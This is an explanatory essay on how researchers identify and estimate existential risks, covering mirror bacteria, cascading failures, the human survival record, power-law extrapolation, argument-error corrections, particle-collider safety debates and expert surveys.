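This is good evidence that lists go out of date, but weaker evidence that most of the danger is unknown. Humanity has survived since 1930, so nobody can check which threats deserved the most probability. By 1930, H. G. Wells had also already described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and Karel Čapek had written *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play in which artificial workers wipe out humanity. An expert in 1930 who left these threats out might have heard of them and found them too odd. If so, asking people to take existing ideas more seriously could help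 as much as asking them to invent new ones. The post allows for this by suggesting that researchers collect the extinction scenarios in fiction, however strange.

The author then uses a simple game to argue for exploration. There are 100 possible extinction events, sorted into categories, some known and some hidden. On each turn, an unlucky roll of the dice makes one of the events happen and ends the game. A surviving player can eliminate a known category, such as all five pandemic events, in one turn. Uncovering a hidden category takes two turns, and eliminating it takes one more. In an extreme version, 82 of the events are hidden, each in a category of its own. Winning takes 264 turns:

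(82 × 2) + 82 + 18 = 264

The player spends 164 of these turns, or 62%, uncovering threats. The author concludes that players should use their early turns to explore.

If each remaining event adds the same small danger to every turn, the player should begin with whatever removes the most danger per turn, regardless of the share of turns spent exploring overall. In the extreme version, eliminating a known event takes one turn, while finding and eliminating a hidden one takes three, so the player should deal with all 18 known events first. Adding up the events still in play on every turn gives 11,856 for that strategy and 14,808 for exploring first, so a player who explores first faces about 25% more danger over the whole game.

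Exploring first makes sense if the hidden categories are large. Suppose the 82 hidden events fall into two categories of 41. Finding and eliminating one category removes almost 14 events per turn, compared with 5 for pandemics. But if uncovering a category took eight turns instead of two, the player would remove only about 4.6 events per turn and should start with pandemics.

The author admits that the model is crude but thinks most realistic changes would favour exploration even more. For example, if new hidden risks appeared during the game, there would be more to find. Other changes would weaken the case for exploration. In the game, a player who has found a threat can always eliminate it in a single turn, whereas people identified the danger of nuclear war decades ago and still live with it. The rules also prevent the number of threats from rising, but research into possible catastrophes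 can give somebody the idea of causing one.

### Preparing for something nobody has identified

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that nobody can work on the threats listed as "other", because nobody knows what they are. Engineers can design a mission to deflect an asteroid because they know what the threat is.

One way to deal with an incomplete list is to prepare for the effects of disasters instead of their causes. A nuclear war, a supervolcano or a large asteroid could each block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Developing emergency food that needs little sunlight would help after any of them, and after an unlisted event that also blocked sunlight. This is a broad measure, an action that lowers many risks at once.

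*What could go wrong?* summarises a method by Avin and colleagues (2018) for finding measures that work against unknown threats. They classify a catastrophe by the critical system it damages, how it spreads around the world, and the level at which prevention fails. They sorted eight example scenarios this way and found the food system vulnerable to many of them. A planner can therefore protect what people need to stay alive without a full list of what might destroy it. But this works only for unknown threats that do familiar kinds of damage; food stocks, for example, would be little use against a permanent dictatorship.

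The other answer is to monitor for unknown threats and identify them while there is still time to respond. The forum post suggests regularly bringing leading scientists and inventors together to look for dangers at the frontier of technology. Something similar has since happened in biology.

### Mirror bacteria, a late addition

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists can make some mirror-image proteins and genetic material, which are useful because natural enzymes barely break them down.

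In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the work because of the danger. Immune systems recognise most microbes by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists thought a mirror bacterium could escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might struggle to digest it. If it could live on nutrients that have no left or right form, it might spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species at once.

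The scientists thought making such an organism was at least a decade away and would take major investment. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They didn't object to research on mirror-image molecules for medicines.

More meetings followed in 2025, including conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Some researchers thought the reaction was going too far. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that year that a mirror organism was still a long way off and that broad restrictions could obstruct useful science. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life in the statement that accompanies its Doomsday Clock, and complained that governments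 still had no international plan for it.

Ord's 2020 table does not include mirror bacteria, although *Wired* magazine had run an article in 2010 about mirror cells that might "kill us all". Until 2024, there was no group with enough expertise in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology to work out whether the danger was real. In the forum game's terms, the threat was hard to uncover but may be easy to eliminate, because few laboratories are trying to make a mirror cell and none is close. Eliminating it would have been harder if the warning had come after somebody had made one.

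Adding a threat to the list doesn't necessarily raise the total. If Ord now gave mirror bacteria a 1 in 300 chance of causing an existential catastrophe (an invented figure), he could subtract it from his "unforeseen" category, which would fall from 3.3% to 3%. He might instead decide that finding one such threat makes it more likely that others exist, and leave "unforeseen" at 3.3%.

Scientists who raise a hypothetical danger in public can come under attack. Slovic and colleagues describe how biologists in the 1970s drew attention to the remote risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. At first people praised them for being responsible. Then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and critics attacked the scientists who had raised them. Experts who remember such an episode may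 be less willing to mention the next unlikely danger they think of.

### Combinations of lesser failures

A list of every individual threat could still miss how they interact. Engineers have learned this from accidents such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables for several safety systems ran close together. If each system had a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance of losing all five would be 1 in 10 billion. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disabled them all, losing all five that way would be a million times more likely, and an engineer who assessed each system separately would miss almost all of the risk.

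Failures can also cause one another. Suppose a financial crash, a war and a famine each have a 10% chance of happening in a given period, and civilisation collapses only if all three occur. If they are independent, the chance of collapse is 0.1%. If a crash raises the chance of war to 50%, and the two together raise the chance of famine to 50%, the chance of this sequence is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Someone who considers each event separately might not see any of them as an existential risk.

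Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that the study of existential risk has concentrated too much on single, spectacular events. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, such as a volcanic eruption that cools the climate. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb, such as small food reserves. Exposure is how much the hazard and the vulnerability overlap, for instance how many people depend on the affected harvests. The formula that combines these three terms is more a guide to thinking than something to calculate with, since they have no agreed units. But it does point to options that a list of hazards would leave out, such as governments storing more food because nobody can stop a volcano from erupting.

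Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities and exposures by whether they come from human nature or where people live, a failure to act, badly designed action, or deliberate choices. Their main example is AI. Much of the research has concentrated on a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with humanity's, but they think much weaker systems could contribute to a catastrophe indirectly. AI surveillance could help the police catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a dictatorship identify its opponents, or reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons and make a first strike more tempting. A technology that lowers one risk and raises two others is hard to record in an assessment that lists AI, pandemics, dictatorship and nuclear war in separate rows.

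They worry that solving the obvious problem could make things worse. A government that has paid for vaccine factories or technical AI research may feel that it has dealt with the danger and put off harder political reforms. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens. Their suggestion that indirect routes to extinction may be more likely than direct ones is also plausible but unmeasured.

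A 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on global risks, gives some support to the idea that combinations of disasters seem more important than most single ones. As *What could go wrong?* reports, he found that most single disasters would probably not kill everyone. After a supervolcano cooled the planet, for example, places such as Australia would still be fairly habitable. He was more concerned about failures of power and food supplies that spread from one system to another and leave the survivors less able to withstand the next disaster. Such cascades don't make extinction likely, because they would also have to reach every group of survivors.

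Nobody could assess every combination separately. The 153 crises that Tähtinen and colleagues listed can form 11,628 pairs and 585,276 groups of three. It is more practical to look for weak points that many combinations share. The 2024 horizon scan identified two, the world's food system and the small number of ports and other hubs that much of its trade depends on.

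## Calculating a probability from records and models, and allowing for error

Researchers have no past human extinctions to count, so they estimate how likely a threat is from indirect evidence, such as how long humans have survived or how often smaller disasters happen.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collects 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. It also rates ten methods of producing such estimates, six of which don't pool several people's opinions.

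| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
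| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |

*Informal ratings by Beard and colleagues.*

The best-known analytical argument, the doomsday argument, is that people alive now are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live, so humanity probably won't last vastly longer than it already has. One version gives humanity less than a 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance within the next century. Bayesian networks are diagrams like fault trees, but the probability of each event can depend on other events. They suit cases like the Browns Ferry fire, where one cause disabled several safety systems. When the review came out, nobody had used one to estimate existential risk directly.

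About 45% of the sources in the review relied at least partly on somebody's opinion rather than on records and models alone. These included every source on AI, the threat with the highest probability in Ord's table.

Beard and colleagues also found that researchers often keep citing weak estimates when better ones exist. For example, existential-risk researchers widely cite a 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Beard and colleagues blame some of the poor practice on concern for reputation, since an author who admits uncertainty looks less credible, and one who sets out every step of their reasoning makes mistakes easier to find.

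Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied that a probability means little until someone has said how severe the event must be. In the summary of his reply, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he notes that Beard and colleagues set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while other researchers set it at extinction. The calculation has two parts:

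P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severe enough, given the event)

Ord reached his 0.1% for nuclear war by multiplying the probability of such a war by the probability that it would lead to existential catastrophe. Someone who counted any collapse of civilisation, and thought collapse five times as likely as existential catastrophe after such a war, would get 0.5% without disagreeing with Ord. Historical records mostly help to estimate the probability of war. The probability of catastrophe after a war depends on how survivors would cope with something no society has been through.

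Baum also noticed that the methods that did best in the review were generally the hardest to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted this but thought the field could easily improve on both counts. For instance, stating a margin of error takes little extra work.

Baum's last point was that people don't always need to know a risk's probability. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. This is true, but it gives little help to anyone dividing a fixed budget, because money spent on one threat can't be spent on another.

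### How long humanity has survived

One of the firmest calculations in the field starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the annual risk from natural causes could be without making that record very surprising. If the risk has a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is:

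P(survival) = e^(−μt)

The chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−2.3), or about 10%, if the annual risk is 1 in 87,000, and roughly one in a million if the annual risk is 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the annual risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

The 10% is the chance that humans would have lasted this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is at least that high. To calculate the second number, a researcher would also need to say how plausible each level of risk seemed before looking at the record.

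A longer record gives a tighter bound. A fossil from Morocco suggests that modern humans are about 315,000 years old, which lowers the bound from 1 in 87,000 a year to 1 in 137,000. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about 2 million years, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. That is about 0.011% over a century, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, since Ord co-wrote the paper.

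This method doesn't require a complete list of hazards. Humans have also survived any natural hazard that nobody has thought of, so the bound already includes it.

But perhaps only species that have survived can do the calculation. If a species takes a long time to develop science, any species that examines its own history will find a long run of survival, even if most similar species died out early. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect, because the evidence comes only from cases where someone is there to observe it.

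Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could matter. In their simplest model, the ability to make scientific observations arises by chance in a single step, with the same probability every year. However low they set that probability, the bound loosens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so unusually early, so their histories would be much shorter than that of humans.

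The selection effect can be much stronger if science always takes a fixed amount of time to develop. If no species could develop it in under 200,000 years, every observer would see at least 200,000 years of survival, and human survival so far would be no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). For the selection effect to explain human survival, the chance of science developing early would have to be even lower. Archaeology suggests that the timing was more flexible, since some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

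The researchers also checked the bound against evidence less tied to how humans came to exist. The highest estimate they found for mammals was 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years. Both are consistent with a low natural risk. One study suggests that eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years, more often than once in 87,000 years. But humans and most other great apes survived the largest recent one without clear signs of a population crash.

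The bound's main limitation is that it covers only dangers that have stayed the same or become less severe. It does not apply to nuclear weapons, and it may not even hold for natural diseases, which can now spread by air travel. Someone who thinks natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year would have to believe that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous under the most cautious bound, or at least 870 times under the tightest.

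To compare natural risks with human-made ones, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used John F. Kennedy's remark that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction, Kennedy's lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction in 1962, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. But Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement and the 0.1% is an assumption, so the case that human-made risks are larger than natural ones depends on a rough guess about human-made risk, even though the natural bound is well calculated.

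### Extending small disasters to large ones

For wars, epidemics and solar storms, researchers have records of many smaller events. They can fit a curve to these and extend it to sizes nobody has seen. They often choose a power law, in which the chance that an event kills at least x people is:

P(at least x deaths) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest death toll to which the curve applies, and the exponent α determines how quickly larger events become rarer. If α is 1, an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely.

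Suppose one event a year kills at least 1,000 people and the exponent is 1. The curve then gives an annual chance of 1 in 8 million that an event kills 8 billion. But the exponent has to be estimated from the data, and with 25 events the usual standard error would be about 0.2. An exponent of 0.8 gives a chance of about 1 in 330,000, and 1.2 gives about 1 in 190 million. The two exponents might fit the records almost equally well, yet extinction is nearly 600 times as likely under the first as under the second.

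The choice of curve can matter even more. Beard and colleagues found that one study of influenza pandemics used an exponential distribution, in which very large events become rare much faster than under a power law. With an average of 10 million deaths per pandemic, an exponential distribution gives a chance of e^(−800), or about 1 in 10^347, that a given pandemic kills at least 8 billion people. A power law that starts at 1 million deaths and has an exponent of 1 gives a chance of 1 in 8,000. A handful of past pandemics may not be enough to tell the two curves apart.

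The same problem affects estimates of the probability of a solar storm like the Carrington event of 1859. One researcher compared his result with an earlier power-law estimate and concluded only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Even a curve that correctly describes past death tolls may be wrong at its far end, for two reasons. First, a process that kills a few billion people might be unable to reach the rest. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A curve of death tolls contains no information about remote islands, so it could make extinction look too likely. Second, a new weapon could make huge death tolls more common than any record suggests,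 in which case the curve would make extinction look too unlikely.

A short record, like one person's experience, can miss rare events. The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo therefore recommends counting near misses as well, such as asteroids that pass close to Earth. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) had no extinction-level attacks to count, so they fitted a power law to deaths from biological warfare and terrorism. They tried a different method for laboratory accidents.

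### Multiplying a chain of steps

Researchers can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened if the steps that would lead to it have happened before. They multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of each later step given those before it, as in the example of a crash that leads to war and famine.

This method became controversial in a dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that 22 virologists had announced they wanted to make strains of a deadly bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals, hoping to learn how such a virus might evolve naturally. Critics feared that a worker would catch an altered virus and carry it out of the laboratory.

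Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, combined the rate at which laboratory workers had caught other pathogens with the chance that an infection would spread. They estimated that a year of research on these novel pathogens in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They also estimated that a pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, so the expected number of deaths was between 2,000 and 1.6 million per laboratory per year. Two months later they had to republish the paragraph containing these figures in an *Erratum* (2015), which shows how easily even a short calculation can go wrong.

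Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the most controversial bird flu experiments, said he would rather have no numbers than ridiculous ones. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he argued that people were giving these estimates a lot of weight and should scrutinise their assumptions. Beard and colleagues report that his own estimate, which used the same simple model for the same risk, differed from Lipsitch and Inglesby's by a factor of more than ten million.

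Disagreements can grow this large because the calculation multiplies the differences at each step. If two people differ by a factor of 215 at each of three steps, their final estimates will differ by a factor of about 10 million. Much of the argument is over which past accidents count. Fouchier thought that older infection records exaggerated the danger because laboratories had become safer. He was also defending his own field, and his opponents had publicly called for a moratorium on it. Both sides could at least see from the calculation which assumptions they needed to argue about.

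Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled it to allow for deliberate misuse, which Gryphon had rated about as serious as accidents. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research took place in the United States, to get a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Over a century, the range is about 1.6% to 55%, wide enough to support either mild concern or alarm. These are chances of a pandemic, and most pandemics would be nowhere near severe enough to cause extinction.

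Multiplying the high ends of all the ranges together can also exaggerate the uncertainty. If three independent quantities each have a 5% chance of exceeding the top of their range, the chance that all three do is only 1 in 8,000. And a modeller can choose inputs to get a particular answer. Beard and colleagues mention an estimate of the probability of nuclear war, made by multiplying the probabilities of four steps, whose author openly selected evidence to avoid appearing alarmist.

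### The chance that the argument is wrong

The margins of error on these estimates usually cover uncertain inputs but not the possibility that the whole calculation is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that for very small probabilities this omission can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report has actually worked out is the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. Either the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens, or the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens anyway. These two cases can't both occur and they cover every way X could happen, so their probabilities add up:

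P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) is P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The second term splits in the same way:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of argument error, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

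The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong, so a better calculation that gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is fairly generous to the scientists. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose.

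Many of those errors would not change a paper's conclusion. The formula accounts for this because P(X|not A) can be small, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues divide argument errors into three types. A calculation can be wrong, as when engineers lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. A model can leave out something important even though the underlying theory is right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Finally, the theory itself can be inadequate. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, without accounting for radioactivity,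 which had not yet been discovered.

If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two types, then:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

With probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99%, for example, the argument has about a 2% chance of being unsound.

The correction matters much less when the calculated probability is fairly high. If an argument gives a 10% risk and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the corrected risk must be between 9.99% and 10.09%. But arguments about a speculative threat may be much less reliable. If such an argument had a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk were only 1% if it was wrong, a calculated 10% would fall to 5.5%. Allowing for argument error raises very small estimates and can lower large ones, so it tends to narrow the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in a list of threats.

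Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no known way for it to do so, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two tiny risks cancel out. They also applied the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

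### Two particle colliders

Physicists have had to defend very small probabilities in public. Before the first atomic bomb tests, some people working on the bomb wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the original analysis that would produce that figure. The physicist Hans Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was far too high.

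Kent wrote mainly about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York. Some people feared that the collisions could create a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms don't have. If a strangelet were stable, negatively charged and able to survive long enough, it might attract nearby nuclei and convert them, and eventually the whole Earth, into more strange matter. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against this convincing.

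Two groups of physicists tried to confirm that the collider was safe without relying entirely on theory. Cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. They called this a safe and stringent bound, and added that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a risk of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 2 in a billion each year, which adds up to one expected catastrophe over 500 million years.

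The other group argued from the survival of the Moon. On its most cautious assumptions, if a collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have created about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. But if the collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's existence therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. In its first paper, the group described this result as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

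Kent thought physicists were treating small probabilities as negligible without considering what was at stake. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British rules on nuclear waste kept the annual risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. By the same standard, an acceptable annual risk of killing everyone would be at most about 1 in 10^15, even without counting future generations.

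He stressed that these were upper bounds and not estimates. If the usual theory is right, the true risk was zero. The 120 deaths are what someone would have to accept if the bound were the only evidence of safety.

By Kent's account, the second group responded by revising its paper, improving its most cautious bound to 1 in 100,000 and removing the reassuring descriptions. It also accepted that further pessimistic assumptions could invalidate the bounds. The group said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and that it found the theoretical arguments compelling on their own. Alvaro de Rújula, who belonged to the first group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others suggested that the collider was acceptable if it was less dangerous than asteroids, which have perhaps a one in a billion chance of causing extinction each year. Kent objected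 that people don't normally accept an avoidable risk just because an unavoidable one exists.

The theoretical case may well have been strong enough. But Kent believed that the American government had approved the experiment partly because of the first version of the paper, and as far as he knew, nobody sought approval again after the revision. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original in 2003. Kent's own paper also contained a mistake, which he corrected in 2015: he had accidentally doubled one of the bounds he quoted.

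In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a different flaw in the experts' argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the experts' conclusion seems to have been right, although their argument was unsound as it stood.

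Ord and colleagues used this history to assess the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to open near Geneva. The main fear this time was that it would create a tiny black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had produced a safety analysis with several layers. According to established theory, a small black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If a black hole were both stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

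Layers like these are the best protection against argument error. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000,000. But arguments about the same collider are rarely independent. Kent had warned that if the theory were wrong, the bounds derived from cosmic rays might be wrong too.

Ord and colleagues praised the analysis but didn't think it settled the matter. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the research, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

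A physicist could reasonably reply that 0.15% is far too high. The safety argument might contain a mistake, but few of the possible mistakes would mean that colliders destroy planets. The Large Hadron Collider's years of safe operation don't settle the disagreement, because they are about equally likely whether the risk is one in a million or one in a trillion.

### The number nobody can support

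The correction's weakness is that it requires an estimate of P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has much idea what this number should be, yet the answer in their one-in-a-billion example depends almost entirely on it.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Corrected total |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
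| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

*The report's calculated risk is one in a billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of argument error.*

The probability used for the case where the argument fails should be whatever a careful person would have believed without that argument. The record of human survival limits how high this probability can be for a natural hazard. There is no such record for a new technology, and someone who starts out worried will usually still be worried after correcting for possible error in the argument.

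In posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 and 2024, Vasco Grilo fitted the tails of statistical distributions to past deaths from war and terrorism and got tiny probabilities of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that such a fit gives a 1 in 10 trillion chance of extinction through war each year. This estimate depends on future wars following the same pattern as past ones. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that this assumption is badly wrong, and the annual risk in that case is 1 in 100,000, the corrected figure is about 1 in 10 million a year. That is a million times the fitted figure, and it would be almost the same if the fit had given 1 in a quadrillion.

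The corrected estimate is still only about 1 in 100,000 over a century, whereas Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe through nuclear war is 1 in 1,000. His estimate includes outcomes other than extinction, which may explain some of the gap. To reach 1 in 1,000 through the correction alone, someone would need to put the chance that the pattern breaks at about 1 in 10, and the annual risk if it does at about 1 in 10,000.

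There are decent reasons to go that high. Almost all the wars in the record were fought without nuclear weapons, and none involved an engineered pandemic. Beard and colleagues warn that simple models are vulnerable to sudden changes of this kind. Counts of war deaths may also miss much of what Baum meant by severity, since a nuclear war could kill most of its victims afterwards, through famine.

A defender of the low figure could reply that weapons have improved enormously over the centuries, and that people who expect the pattern to break should explain why it would break by so much. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 is also a strong claim about nuclear war, and it needs its own evidence about how cold and dark the climate would become and who would still have food.

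The tiny estimate is therefore too confident as a statement of the actual risk, but the correction can't show that the risk is large. Ord and colleagues suggest ways to reduce P(not A), the chance of argument error. Researchers can check a model's predictions against smaller disasters, have other people repeat the calculation independently, and assign a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. P(X|not A) remains a matter of judgement, and researchers who want something better than their own guess usually ask other experts.

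## Asking experts and forecasters

The quickest way to get a probability from experts is to survey them and take the median answer. This costs little, but the experts may spend only seconds on each question, interpret the wording differently and never have to defend their numbers.

Structured elicitation is slower. *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?* (Cruickshank, 2018) describes it as a way of getting experts to give probability distributions for important quantities, traditionally in a face-to-face interview. A good interviewer first agrees with the expert on what the question means, then goes through the evidence, and only then asks for numbers. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three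 rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group. But when the answers converge, it can be hard to tell whether the experts learned something or just disliked being far from the middle.

A forecasting tournament also scores people on their accuracy. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the best-known example, which was run for the American intelligence research agency IARPA. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. They recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". The superforecasters built their track record on questions that were answered within about two years, such as who would win a foreign election, and nobody has such a record in forecasting extinction.

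### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. Most of them worked on threats other than AI, such as asteroids and nuclear weapons. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers but not the number of people who answered.

| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
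|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

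Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, which would use tiny machines to build things atom by atom, tied with AI for first place. Twelve years later, Ord gave AI 10% and included nanotechnology in the 2% for his "other" row. In the meantime, AI had advanced much faster than atom-by-atom manufacturing, and people's attention probably followed, though nobody had proved that nanotechnology weapons were impossible.

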